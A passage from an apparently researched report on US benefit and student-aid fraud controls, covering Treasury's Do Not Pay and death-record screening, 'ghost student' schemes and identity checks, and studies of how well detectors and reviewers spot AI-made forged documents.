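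Earlier totals also combined different kinds of results. In fiscal 2023 the Treasury reported $652.7 million prevented or recovered across the government, but only $45.8 million of that, or 7 percent, was in payments that Do Not Pay had helped prevent or confirm as improper. The total for fiscal 2024 rose to more than $4 billion. About $2.5 billion of it came from identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury*. Miskell separately reported $1.9 billion in check fraud prevented or recovered over fiscal 2024 and 2025. Catching stolen or altered checks is useful, but it is little evidence of how well an agency screens applications.

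Do Not Pay now runs the technology for a federal system that compares benefit rolls across states to find people receiving public benefits in more than one. The system identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025. Miskell did not say how much the states stopped or recovered. The matches can include people who moved and forgot to cancel a benefit as well as deliberate fraudsters.

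By July 2026, the death screening that followed the executive order had covered over 885 million payments worth about $2.77 trillion. The Treasury flagged more than 4,900 of them, worth about $99 million, and returned them to the agencies for review before any money went out, according to its *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*. The flagged payments were about one in 180,000. They averaged about $20,000 each, more than six times the average for all the payments screened, so most were probably not monthly benefits.

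By October, $3.7 trillion in payments had been screened and $175 million returned. KTVU's *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted in July that the screening could stop up to $350 million by the end of the year. WBAP's *Treasury Says New Safeguards Screened $3.7 Trillion, Blocked $175 Million* (2026) counts the returned money as blocked, but an agency that reviews a returned payment may find that the payee is alive or that the payment is still due. The Treasury has not published how many reviews reached either conclusion.

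Many agencies already check for deaths earlier in the process, so a low count of matches at the last step may mean that those checks work rather than that the screening failed. Either way, the low count means that payments to dead people make up a tiny part of improper payments, at least among those the Treasury makes.

### What death records cost

Social Security keeps a full file of death records and a public version that leaves out deaths reported by states. For years, Do Not Pay could use only the public version, because Social Security believed it could not legally share the full file. Congress authorized a three-year trial of the full file that began in December 2023, and the number of death matches rose by 174 percent in 2024.

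The Treasury calculated that the first year of the trial helped to prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in improper payments at a cost of $4.6 million, a return of about 23 to 1. That ratio leaves out most of what the government pays for the data. The states own their death records, and Social Security paid them $23.8 million for the data in 2024, up from $8.8 million the year before. Even if that whole amount were charged to the trial, the benefits would have been more than four times the cost. Charging it all to the trial would overstate the cost, since Social Security and other agencies use the same records for their own programs.

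The price rose because Social Security signed new contracts, which it expects to cost $132 million over five years. It now pays $9.08 for a record that arrives within six business days of a death, up from $3.73, and less for slower ones. Paying more for faster records makes sense because a late record cannot stop a payment already sent. GAO objected to how Social Security arrived at the prices. The law ties them to the states' costs, but Social Security never collected the information needed to calculate those costs, so it does not know whether it is paying too much or too little.

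GAO also found that Social Security had divided the bill among agencies without a sound method. Social Security cut its own share from $10.1 million in 2024 to an estimated $6.0 million in 2025, while the Treasury's rose from $4.1 million to $9.2 million. The agency agreed to fix these problems, but GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open.

Before the fixes were in place, Congress passed the *Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act* (2026), which became law on February 10, 2026. It gives Do Not Pay permanent access to the full file from December 27, when the trial authority expires. The act also bars Social Security from adding a death to the shared records without "clear and convincing evidence", and requires it to tell the agencies that receive the records when it finds a mistake. These safeguards matter more as sharing expands, because one wrong entry can now interrupt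 a living person's payments from several agencies at once.

### Legal limits on sharing

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars a federal agency from giving a person's records to another agency without that person's written consent. Do Not Pay relies on an exception for a "routine use" compatible with the reason the agency collected the information. A 1988 amendment gave people the right to contest a computer match and required a written agreement for each matching program, including an analysis of its costs and benefits.

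The executive order directed the Treasury to waive those agreements where the law allows. Since September 2025, four-year waivers have covered many kinds of payment, including grants and insurance claims. Agencies must still sign a data-sharing agreement, give public notice and let people contest matches, according to the Congressional Research Service. They no longer have to analyze costs and benefits, though this may be a small loss in practice. One agreement for checking Medicare providers listed a cost of $351,430 over three years but did not estimate the savings.

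Other laws restrict access to some of the most useful records. Tax returns are confidential unless a statute specifically allows their disclosure, and only certain agencies can use the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of people who have started jobs. Unlike a death file, these records could reveal that a claimant is hiding work or income.

Agencies' reported figures on the causes of overpayments suggest that this gap matters. The Congressional Research Service attributes $1.5 billion in overpayments to problems with death data, compared with $31.6 billion for identity, $68.9 billion for employment and $80.2 billion for financial information. It labels these figures fiscal 2024, but the full list adds up to far more than the $162 billion in improper payments reported for that year. The categories must overlap or cover several years, so the ranking is more informative than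 the amounts.

Miskell proposed a compromise for tax records, in which agencies could use Do Not Pay to get yes-or-no answers to specific questions. An agency could check whether someone's income was below a certain amount in a given year without seeing the tax return. This would reveal much less than sharing the return. However, enough queries could still reveal detailed information about a person, and a wrong answer could delay a genuine claim. The proposal needs new legislation.

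### Matching and AI-made applications

The pandemic programs in PRAC's test predate ChatGPT, so the results are not direct evidence about AI-made applications. But matching only compares a few fields on an application with official records, so a convincing story or pay stub does not help an applicant pass.

An invented applicant should therefore fail the check. If Social Security never issued the number, the check shows this immediately. If the number belongs to someone else, as in many synthetic identities, the name or birth date should not match. PRAC could not say how many of its 1.4 million questionable numbers involved synthetic identities, because Social Security returned only a code for each record, not the true details.

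Most of Do Not Pay's databases, though, list people who may be ineligible, such as those who have died, gone to prison or defaulted on a loan. A search for an invented person will find nothing in those lists, and a busy caseworker could easily mistake that for a pass. To catch an invented applicant, the agency needs Social Security to confirm that the number, name and birth date belong together. In January 2026 Miskell was still asking Congress for authority to offer that check to all programs through Do Not Pay. By October the Treasury had added what it called "select verification" against Social Security's records, so coverage had improved but was apparently still partial.

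AI also lets fraudsters send more applications. Computers can handle the volume, since Social Security already verifies more than two billion numbers a year, but people have to resolve the mismatches. At the 3.6 percent failure rate in PRAC's sample, a million applications would leave staff with 36,000 cases to examine. Large numbers of invented applicants would add to those cases and delay the honest applicants among them.

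PRAC's other approach may be better suited to mass-produced claims, because however varied the applicants' stories are, the money has to reach accounts that the fraudsters control. PRAC looks for applications that share a phone number, email address, bank account or internet address, and it can compare them with data on more than 100,000 known fraud schemes.

A living person's complete stolen identity can still pass a check against official records, whether the thief wrote the application by hand or used AI. Checking who owns the bank account can stop a thief who sends the money to an account in another name, but not a thief who controls an account in the victim's name, so the agency also needs identity proofing.

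## Fake students and United States student aid: checking who is applying

Criminals have stolen federal student aid by enrolling at US colleges under other people's names. These "ghost students" can pass a check against official records because the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers belong to real people. The Department of Education says it prevented $1 billion of this fraud in 2025, but it announced the figure without explaining the calculation. Since April 2026 the department has scored applications for fraud risk as people fill them in, and it asks high-risk applicants for an identity card and a live picture. Very few of the people it flags have proved that they are genuine, but nobody knows how many of the rest were genuine students who gave up.

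### How the scheme works

Fraudsters first get someone's personal details, such as a name, Social Security number, address and high school. They sometimes buy these on the dark web, according to Blake's Newsweek article *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (2026). They usually target people who went straight from high school to work. These people have no college record, so the Education Department has nothing to compare the application with, according to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026). Some schemes use synthetic identities instead, but a Social Security check should catch more of those.

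The fraudster then files a Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), the form for federal grants and loans, and applies to a college. Community colleges are attractive because they generally admit anyone who applies and teach many courses online. The government sends the aid to the college, which deducts tuition and fees and refunds the rest to the student. The fraudster wants this refund, which is larger when tuition is low.

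Some colleges confirm attendance before they release money, so a fake student may need to do some coursework. Chatbots keep many fake students enrolled just long enough to collect the aid, according to NewsNation's *'Ghost students' scam targeting federal student loans*. But Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald has said that fraudsters try to keep a fake student enrolled for many semesters, each of which can bring another payment.

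The refunds go to bank accounts that the fraudsters control, and the Justice Department says dozens of Americans have opened accounts for this purpose. One defendant allegedly received more than 700 refunds worth about $1.44 million, or roughly $2,000 each. People whose identities were stolen may not find out until a loan appears on their credit report. One Wisconsin man learned from an investigator in Nebraska that someone had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026).

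### What AI does in the scheme

McDonald gave the most detailed official account of AI's role at a press conference on October 29, 2026. McDonald said fraudsters use AI to fill out applications and complete coursework, and that some create the appearance of a student in an online classroom, according to Slashdot's *Thousands of 'Ghost Students' Use AI to Steal Millions In Student Loans* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica report.

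No court had yet tested those statements. The Justice Department announced charges against five people that day over apparently unrelated schemes that allegedly took a total of $2.9 million. One defendant had pleaded not guilty, three had not entered pleas, and the fifth's indictment was still sealed, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026).

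The claim about coursework is plausible because a chatbot can write a short essay or a discussion post, and an instructor who never meets the class has little to compare it with. The speed of an application is weaker evidence of generative AI. Blake reports that automated systems can submit an application within seconds, while a person might need 20 to 30 minutes, but an ordinary script can also fill in a form.

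The U.S. Department of Education's statements about bots are harder to rely on, because its description of the same money seems to have changed. In 2025 it announced that nearly $40 million in loans and $6 million in grants had gone to "ineligible individuals". It discussed this money alongside its efforts to flag people suspected of using someone else's identity, and did not mention bots. In December it said that more than $40 million had gone to "companies using bots disguised as fake students", but gave no evidence for the new description. Some of these applicants may well have been bots, but the $40 million is not a sound estimate of losses to AI.

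### How much money was lost

The same two announcements are the source of the department's figure of nearly $90 million. The first called it money paid to ineligible recipients, and the second called it money "fraudulently disbursed". The parts listed in the first announcement come to about $86 million:

| What the department found | Amount |
|---|---|
| Aid paid to people listed as dead, over three years | More than $30 million |
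| Loans paid while a routine check of student records was switched off | About $10 million |
| Loans paid to ineligible individuals, in a review of identity fraud | Nearly $40 million |
| Grants paid to ineligible individuals, in the same review | $6 million |

Only the last two amounts, about $46 million, are clearly connected to suspected identity fraud. The $10 million may have gone to real students, since the check that was switched off looks for problems such as students having used up their lifetime limit on grants. Some payments to dead people probably involved stolen identities, but a match with death records does not prove this.

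The best state figures come from California. According to Blake, its 116 community colleges identified 31.4 percent of applications as fraudulent in 2024, and fake students received about $10 million in federal aid and $3 million in state aid. *The high-stakes arms race* (Brunette, 2025), a Thomson Reuters Institute article, applies the percentage to applicants for financial aid. Blake and ABC News both apply it to college applicants, which is more likely to be right. The two groups differ because someone can apply to a college without applying for aid.

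A count of fake applications can be misleading about the money lost. Nearly a third of applications in California were fake, but the $13 million loss is modest for a system with more than two million students. The colleges check for fraud when people apply, register for courses and request aid, looking for signs such as mismatched time zones and illogical combinations of courses. Instructors also set early assignments, such as a video introduction, and before any aid goes out they drop students who do not take part. Generative AI could weaken that last check, since it can produce the assignments, including the videos.

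National totals vary widely. The FBI has identified more than $32 million in losses from ghost student schemes and believes the true total is much higher. The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 'ghost student' scammers* (2026) reports that investigators estimate the total at about $200 million. An official in the Education Department's inspector general's office told Good Morning America that the government had investigated more than $350 million in ghost student fraud over five years.

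Another common figure is $130 million, which was first given as a possible loss and later reported as an actual one. In October, officials said the Education Department had found over 830,000 "potentially fraudulent" student aid accounts, and that losses would come close to $130 million if all of them were ghost students. By mid-November, ABC News was reporting, from an interview with an FBI official, that 830,000 fraudulent accounts had been used to steal more than $130 million. The October version is more cautious and gives the basis for the number. The total averages about $157 per account, so most of the accounts presumably never received any money.

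Investigators have recovered little so far. Alongside the October charges, they seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency from a network associated with Kenyan nationals. By November the FBI had 47 investigations open, and the inspector general's office has reported more than 200.

Much of this work began when the inspector general's office analyzed aid records and noticed suspicious patterns. The FBI then traced the money. The defendant in Nebraska, however, came to the authorities' attention because a roommate reported an alleged recruitment attempt.

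### From checking almost nobody to screening every form

The department says it required less than 1 percent of applicants to verify their identity after the Biden administration relaxed the rules during the pandemic. In March 2025 it resumed using data models to flag applicants suspected of using a stolen identity.

In June 2025 the US Department of Education told colleges to check the identity of certain first-time applicants before paying them. These students had to show an unexpired government photo ID in person or on a live video call, and the college had to keep a copy, according to Biometric Update's *New identity checks reshaping US federal student aid*. The department flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities in the first week.

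A vendor began selecting applicants for these checks in fall 2025, according to *ED's plan to weed out fake student aid applications*, a CC Daily article by a government relations manager at the American Association of Community Colleges. Colleges still had to carry out the checks. They had long asked the department to identify fraudulent applicants before sending the forms to colleges.

The department started doing this on April 26, 2026, when it built risk scoring into the FAFSA itself. The system scores each applicant at the end of the student's part of the form, using answers and other data from the whole session. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out four levels of risk. (Federal Student Aid is the office in the department that runs the program.)

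| Risk level | What the applicant has to do | What happens to the form |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing extra | Goes through normally |
| Moderate | Nothing extra | Goes through with a warning to colleges, which may check identity themselves |
| High | Show an ID and take a live picture | Goes through if the check succeeds; otherwise the department rejects it |
| Highest | Contact a college, because the online check is not available | The department rejects it |

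A student whose form is rejected for fraud risk can still prove their identity to a college, which then records an override that clears the form. Other colleges listed on the form may accept that result or do their own check.

The department also ran the new screening once on all the 2026–27 forms it had already received and selected about 300,000 for colleges to verify. Because of a technical limitation, it had to put these students in a verification category that covers financial details as well as identity. Colleges do not have to verify financial figures that came directly from the tax authority, so source verification saves work.

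The screening has some deliberate gaps. It covers the student but not parents who contribute to the form. If the system breaks down, the application goes through with a note, and the college does not have to act on it. This prevents an outage from locking students out, but some forms may go through without a score.

### How the camera check works

High-risk applicants have to use a phone or tablet to present an ID, such as a driver's license or passport, and take a picture. Those filling in the form on a computer scan a code to continue on a mobile device. The process is automated and alerts the applicant if a picture is unreadable.

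Federal Student Aid does not describe the software in detail, but remote identity proofing usually starts with a picture of an ID card. The software reads the name and birth date from the picture and looks for signs of forgery. This is much more reliable if the system can also confirm the card with the office that issued it. California's community colleges have worked with the state's motor vehicle department on a mobile ID for their students.

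Face comparison then measures how similar the applicant's face is to the photo on the card. The operator sets the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold stops more impostors, but it also rejects more genuine students whose photos are old or badly lit. A match shows only that the two pictures appear to be of the same person, so it is weak evidence of identity if the card is forged.

The liveness check may ask the applicant to move, or look for signs that the camera is pointed at a screen, a printed photo or a mask. Generated video is a threat, especially in an injection attack, where the attacker feeds video into the system in place of the camera's picture. Software that looks only for a screen or mask can miss this, because nothing fake is in front of a camera. A good system also tests whether the video came from a real camera.

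Device signals are details about an applicant's phone and connection. They can show, for example, that one device has submitted applications for many people. Their advantage is that they don't depend on whether a face looks real. Biometric Update reports that banks commonly use these signals to detect fraud rings, but warns that collecting them can amount to surveillance of people who only want a public benefit. The department says its screening technology comes from a leading financial services firm, but doesn't say which signals the technology uses.

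The main US standard for checking identity is the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which define three levels of confidence. The middle level, Identity Assurance Level 2, is the usual benchmark for proving identity remotely. NIST revised the guidelines in 2025 and added requirements on injected and forged video.

Federal Student Aid's announcement of the camera check does not mention this standard or give results from tests with generated or injected video, so it is hard to judge how often a fake face would get through. In June 2026 Rep. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education committee, told the House that the screening system was still being tested and that Congress had seen no meaningful evidence of how well it worked (Congressional Record, 2026).

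Live video calls with college staff may not catch fake students. A trained person can ask unexpected questions and notice odd behavior, but if McDonald is right that some fraudsters can already simulate a student in an online class, they may be able to do the same on a call with the financial aid office. An in-person check avoids generated video, though it is the least convenient option for online students.

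### The claim of $1 billion prevented

In December 2025 the department announced that it had prevented more than $1 billion in student aid fraud since January. It credited the new controls, including the identity checks that began in June. The department did not say in the announcement how many applications it counted, how much aid it assumed each would have received, or whether it subtracted fraud that colleges would have caught anyway.

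A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Education Secretary Linda McMahon has said that 1,834 ghost students in Minnesota received $12.5 million, according to Alpha News' *US House approves legislation aimed at stopping student aid fraud*. That is about $6,800 each. If each of the nearly 150,000 suspects from the first week of checks had received that much, the total would have been about $1 billion.

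But many fake applicants never get paid, even without a federal check. At $157 each, the average implied by the Justice Department's figures for suspect accounts, stopping the same 150,000 would have saved about $24 million. The Education Department may not have used either calculation, and it flagged more people after the first week. The $1 billion is best read as a claim about how much fraudsters tried to get, which could be far more than they would have received.

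The government investigated $350 million in fraud over five years, an average of $70 million a year. Undetected fraud would raise that figure, possibly by a lot, but actual losses would have to be over ten times higher to reach $1 billion a year.

Some of the U.S. Department of Education's other savings claims are doubtful too. When it launched the new screening, the department said that better data sharing on deaths had saved taxpayers more than $30 million and that restoring the check of student records had saved more than $10 million. It had earlier reported these same amounts as money already paid out in error. Stopping similar payments in future would save money, but the department gave no separate estimate of those savings.

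Rep. Burgess Owens told the House that the 2026 screening system blocked $60 million in its first two weeks. By June 10, about six weeks after the launch, the total was more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement*. The department forecasts that its efforts will save over $1 billion in this year's application cycle, separate from the claim for 2025. The same questions about counting apply to these newer figures.

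### How many flagged applicants were genuine

The department has repeatedly said that its system flags very few genuine students. The best evidence is a figure from CC Daily that 0.4 percent of the students flagged since vendor screening began in fall 2025 were legitimate and took the extra steps to verify their identity. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 300,000 forms flagged in spring 2026 would belong to legitimate students who then verified their identity.

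The low figure of 0.4 percent suggests that most of the people flagged were fake, since someone who wants to attend college has a strong reason to respond. But it is only the minimum share of flagged applicants who were genuine, because it leaves out real students who missed the message, lacked an ID, or decided not to enroll. If even 5 percent of the 300,000 were genuine, that would be 15,000 students. The department could estimate the actual share by taking a random sample of flagged applicants who never responded and trying to reach them by other means.

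The figure also predates the camera check. The system now rejects students who fail or abandon that check, so the 2025 results may not be a good guide to how many genuine students it turns away.

### The burden on colleges and students

Colleges bear most of the financial risk. A college that pays a fake student has to return the money, even if the department never flagged the application and the college had no reason to be suspicious. "The financial responsibility for improper payments lies with the school," according to Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026). The federal government can therefore get its money back without anyone catching the thief, and colleges have a strong reason to check applicants carefully.

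The new screening reduces colleges' work because they can ignore a rejected application if the person has not enrolled or been admitted. But they cannot refuse to deal with an admitted or enrolled student just because the department considers that student risky, and they must offer an alternative to anyone who cannot come in person. They must still look for ghost students who want only state aid or access to college services, since those people may never file a FAFSA.

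Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) recommends further checks shortly before payment. The College of Eastern Idaho, for example, confirms attendance in all courses during the first ten days before releasing aid that was not ready for the first payment date. Nevada State University searches for suspicious activity before it issues refunds. Other colleges freeze an account as soon as something looks wrong, or examine students who have enrolled at several institutions but earned few credits.

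These late checks can catch a fraudster who has passed every identity check. Attendance becomes a weaker test if AI can do the coursework, but a suspicious bank account or a history of dropping out after each payment is still a warning sign.

Extra checks can be demanding for genuine students. The University of Maryland Global Campus may ask for a photo ID, a live selfie, a notarized form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. A student who is estranged from their family or recently lost their home could struggle to provide all of these.

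The federal camera check requires less of students, but it can still be hard to complete. They can't use a laptop camera, although they can borrow a phone or tablet. They have to finish in one sitting, with only a short time to fetch an ID. Students in prison are not exempt, and those without a mobile device have to go through their college. Biometric Update points out that people in rural areas or without reliable broadband may also find video calls difficult.

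Even a short delay can hurt students who are wrongly flagged. Scott told the House that they might be unable to pay for housing, transportation or books while they waited. But weak checks also hurt students, because ghost students take places in required courses and victims of identity theft have to get loans they never took out removed from their credit records.

### The bill in Congress

The department introduced the current screening on its own authority, so a later administration could end it. The No Aid for Ghost Students Act, sponsored by Owens, would require screening by law. The department would have to assess every FAFSA for a "reasonable suspicion of identity fraud" and tell both the applicant and the colleges if it found one. A college could not pay that applicant until it had confirmed their identity in person, on a live video call, through a check that meets NIST's Level 2, or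 by another method the department considered at least as good.

The bill would also let the department prioritize compliance reviews of colleges with a pattern of paying flagged applicants, unless the colleges could show they had done the required checks. Scott objected that the bill does not define reasonable suspicion and that the administration could use the reviews to target colleges it dislikes. Rep. Tim Walberg, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that the system checks only for signs of fraud and that colleges would have a chance to show they had complied.

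Scott's other objection, that Congress should wait for evidence, is stronger. The bill would require an annual evaluation of the system's effectiveness, which would be better evidence than press releases. But it does not specifically require the department to count the genuine students it flags or to test the checks against AI-generated video.

The House education committee approved the bill 30 to 3 in March 2026, and the full House passed it 249 to 172 on June 10, according to Carrasco's *House Passes No Aid for Ghost Students Act*. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the HELP Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *No Aid for Ghost Students Act of 2026* (2026). Sen. Ashley Moody has introduced a companion bill, which the committee had not considered by mid-June.

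Congress was still considering the bill at the end of November, according to Blake. By then, its start date for mandatory screening, October 1, 2026, had passed. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

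## AI-made documents: what detection tests have found

Neither software nor experienced staff can reliably tell a good forgery from a genuine document. In a large 2026 test of AI-made document images, nine detectors averaged between 51 and 70 percent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. In a much smaller test, three people who had worked in loan processing or underwriting found real evidence of forgery in about one file in ten. Some tools do far better on particular kinds of forgery. Researchers made almost all of the forgeries, so the results are a better guide to how each check fails than to how often fraudsters succeed. An agency can avoid much of the problem by confirming the details directly with the employer, bank or clinic, although that method has limits too.

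### A test of nine detectors

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of examples on which researchers compare tools. It contains 27,000 fake images of documents such as receipts, invoices, newspapers and exam papers, made with 13 AI generators and editors, and an equal number of genuine ones. Some of the fakes are whole documents that a model generated from a written description. Most are photos of real documents in which a model changed a detail such as an amount or a date. A smaller group contains similar edits to digital documents that were never printed or photographed.

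The detectors look for faint traces that image generators leave in the pixels, and most were trained on photos of ordinary scenes. Six of the nine averaged below 60 percent accuracy on the documents. The best, PROBE, averaged 70.2 percent, but its accuracy was 99.5 percent on documents from one generator and 51.2 percent on documents from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image* why detectors tend to miss fakes made with new generators. Each generator leaves its own traces, which are mixed up with the content and style of the picture, so a detector tends to learn the traces of the generators in its training data. An agency cannot control which generator a fraudster uses.

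Edited digital documents were the hardest to detect. On one set, a detector called B-Free classified only 17.5 percent of the images correctly. Half of the images were genuine, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 65 percent of the genuine documents and missed at least 65 percent of the fakes. This matters for benefit agencies because many payslips and bank statements now start as digital files.

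In a smaller experiment, Fu and colleagues adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine images, then counted how many fakes it caught. The best detector caught 59 percent of fake documents, compared with 73 percent of fake photos of ordinary scenes made in the same way. If an agency ran that detector on 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them forged, it would catch about 590 forgeries and flag about 4,950 genuine documents, so about nine in ten warnings would be wrong.

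Better training improves detection. The researchers trained their own detector on photos of documents and had it examine the part of each page with the most text, where the traces are usually clearest. It averaged 85.3 percent, but scored only 66 and 50 percent on the two sets of edited digital documents. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) presents a newer detector that reached 95.77 percent accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2. Detectors can evidently become accurate on a particular generator's images, but an agency that relied on them would have to keep updating them as new generators came out.

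The UK government is testing deepfake detectors, and the tax authority is one of the departments involved. Its February 2026 case study, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, gives no results and covers fake video, images and audio rather than forged paperwork.

### Small edits and poor scans

A fraudster who already has a real payslip may need to change only one number. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, used AI to alter a single field in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. The altered area was typically less than 1 percent of the image. The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

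TruFor, a leading detector, scored 0.75 on AI-edited images, down from the 0.96 its developers had reported on older forgeries. DocTamper, which specializes in documents, fell from 0.98 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. The earlier scores came from different images, so AI editing may not explain all of either drop.

Detectors also struggle with older forgeries. In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 14 detectors on eight collections of forgeries that predate generative AI editing, and none worked reliably as supplied. Forged areas made up 0.27 to 4.17 percent of these images, compared with 10 to 30 percent of the photos researchers usually use to test such tools. The detectors often scored the forged area higher than the rest of the page, but still too low to trigger a warning at the usual setting.

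In the cases Zhao and colleagues examined, adjusting that setting on just ten sample documents closed 39 to 55 percent of the gap between a detector's usual score and its best possible one. An agency should therefore test and adjust a detector on its own forms before relying on a vendor's accuracy figure.

Detectors sometimes flag genuine documents as fake because the copies are poor. In *TwoHead-SwinFPN* (2026), a test of a detector for identity documents, the detector wrongly flagged 46 genuine images. Image compression accounted for 43 percent of these errors and scanner distortion for another 28 percent. Compression also made the detector miss some forgeries. A claimant with an old phone or a bad scanner is therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged.

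The evidence on fully generated identity cards is mixed. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models could imitate a card's general appearance but not the structural details that a forensic examiner checks, and concludes that people may be overestimating the risk. Denyer and Sibthorpe (2026), in *Closer to home*, report that the property software company MRI Software found that standard checking tools flagged only 26 percent of 200 AI-generated IDs. Both findings could be right, because a fake that would fail a forensic examination may still pass a routine check of an uploaded photo.

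Simiao Ren of Scam.ai, a company that sells document-fraud detection, worked on the Wu and Zhao studies and on two other experiments with receipts and loan papers. The company gains if agencies lose confidence in their current checks. Fu and colleagues, at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, found much the same weakness in existing detectors, which makes the Wu and Zhao results easier to believe.

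### Evidence inside the file

Besides the visible page, a PDF contains details such as the program that made it, the fonts it uses and sometimes earlier versions of the text. Software can check these details, known as metadata and file structure, for signs that someone has edited the document.

In *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026), the French researchers Millet, Valade and colleagues tested detection software on sick-leave certificates, which are much closer to benefit claims than receipts are. They report that France's national health insurer detected and stopped €49 million of fraud involving falsified certificates in 2025. On one falsified certificate, the software found that the text stored in the file named one doctor while the visible page named another, a mismatch that a person reading the page could not have seen.

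The same software also rated an unaltered letter as a moderate risk, scoring it 33 out of 100, compared with 54 for the falsified certificate. It did so mainly because the letter lacked an optional block of metadata that many ordinary programs never write. A feature that is unusual in one clinic's files may be normal in another's.

In *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026) tested software that compares each certificate with genuine ones from the same issuer. They invented two online medical services, recorded the normal features of each one's files, and forged the issue date or verification code on test certificates in six ways. The software caught all 300 of the simpler forgeries and flagged none of the 60 genuine certificates. Without these records, it gave every certificate the same score, whether forged or genuine.

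The software missed all 60 of the most careful forgeries, which matched every feature in the profile. It caught all 300 forgeries in the other groups, but it applies fixed rules, so every certificate forged by the same method got the same verdict. The 300 successes therefore show only that it can catch five methods of forgery. The researchers say that the results are not estimates of real-world rates.

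These checks take a median of about two-thirds of a second per document. But an agency needs the original file, because a photo or scan of a printout contains none of this evidence. It also needs a set of verified documents from each issuer. Collecting these may be practical for a large payroll company but not for thousands of small employers. When an issuer updates its software, the checks will flag its genuine documents until someone approves a new profile.

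### Sums, dates and repeated details

Other checks use the document's contents. On a payslip, gross pay minus deductions should equal net pay, and the running totals should rise correctly from one month to the next. The layout should match other payslips from the same employer. These checks still work on a photo if the software can read the numbers.

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, can do this kind of checking. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models in February 2026 on 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 real ones. Thirty people also rated how realistic the receipts looked.

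| Reviewer | AI-made receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |

Grok 4 caught nearly every fake, but only because it flagged nearly every receipt, real or fake. The two most useful models, Claude and Gemini, benefited from arithmetic errors in the fakes. Claude reported a wrong sum in 97.2 percent of the AI-made receipts and Gemini in 85.9 percent. The people were better than any of the models at seeing visual differences between real and fake receipts, but a small arithmetic error, such as a subtotal that is off by 25 cents, does not make a receipt look fake.

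The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human participants. The researchers asked them only about appearance, and participants typically spent 14 seconds on each receipt. Zhang and colleagues counted any rating of three or less out of five as a verdict of "fake", though no participant made that judgment.

Wrong sums will also become less useful for detection, because forgers can correct them and image generators are improving. Zhang and colleagues estimated that Claude and Gemini would each keep about 94 percent of their original score if they had to rely on other clues, such as implausible addresses. This suggests that the fakes had many other mistakes. A forger who alters a genuine document starts with far fewer mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' test of single-field edits, the older model GPT-4o scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

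Models built for detection may do better. *DocShield* (2026) describes one that scored 79.8 percent on a test of altered text, against 56.4 percent for GPT-4o, but the test used photos of signs and storefronts rather than documents. The model takes about 35 seconds per image, far longer than a check of the file structure. A million documents would need nearly 10,000 hours of computing time, though several machines could share the work.

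An agency can also look for details reused across applications, such as the same payslip background, reference number or photographed tabletop under different names. The benchmarks test detection on one document at a time, so they do not measure how well this works. Generative AI weakens this check by making documents easy to vary. Shared bank accounts, which PRAC looks for, are harder for a fraud ring to avoid.

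### Provenance marks

Provenance marks are meant to show where a document or image came from. One type is a watermark, an invisible pattern that an AI generator adds to its pictures. The watermark in *TAG-WM* (2025) can also reveal which parts of a picture someone changed later. A watermark is good evidence that a picture came from AI, but a missing one is not evidence that a document is genuine, because fraudsters can use a generator that adds no watermark or edit a real document by hand.

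A digital signature is more useful to a benefit agency because it can confirm who issued a document, so the agency doesn't have to look for signs of AI. The employer or clinic attaches a code that software can check against the file's contents. Most sick-leave certificates have no such signature, according to El Jakani and colleagues. They also cite earlier research in which attackers changed what a reader saw in a signed PDF while the signature still appeared valid. Agencies therefore need software that checks whether the signature applies to what the page shows, and most issuers would have to start signing their documents.

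### What staff notice

The most relevant test of human reviewers, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. AI agents replaced the holders' identities with those of three invented applicants but left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged. Three freelancers with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's documents without knowing they were forged.

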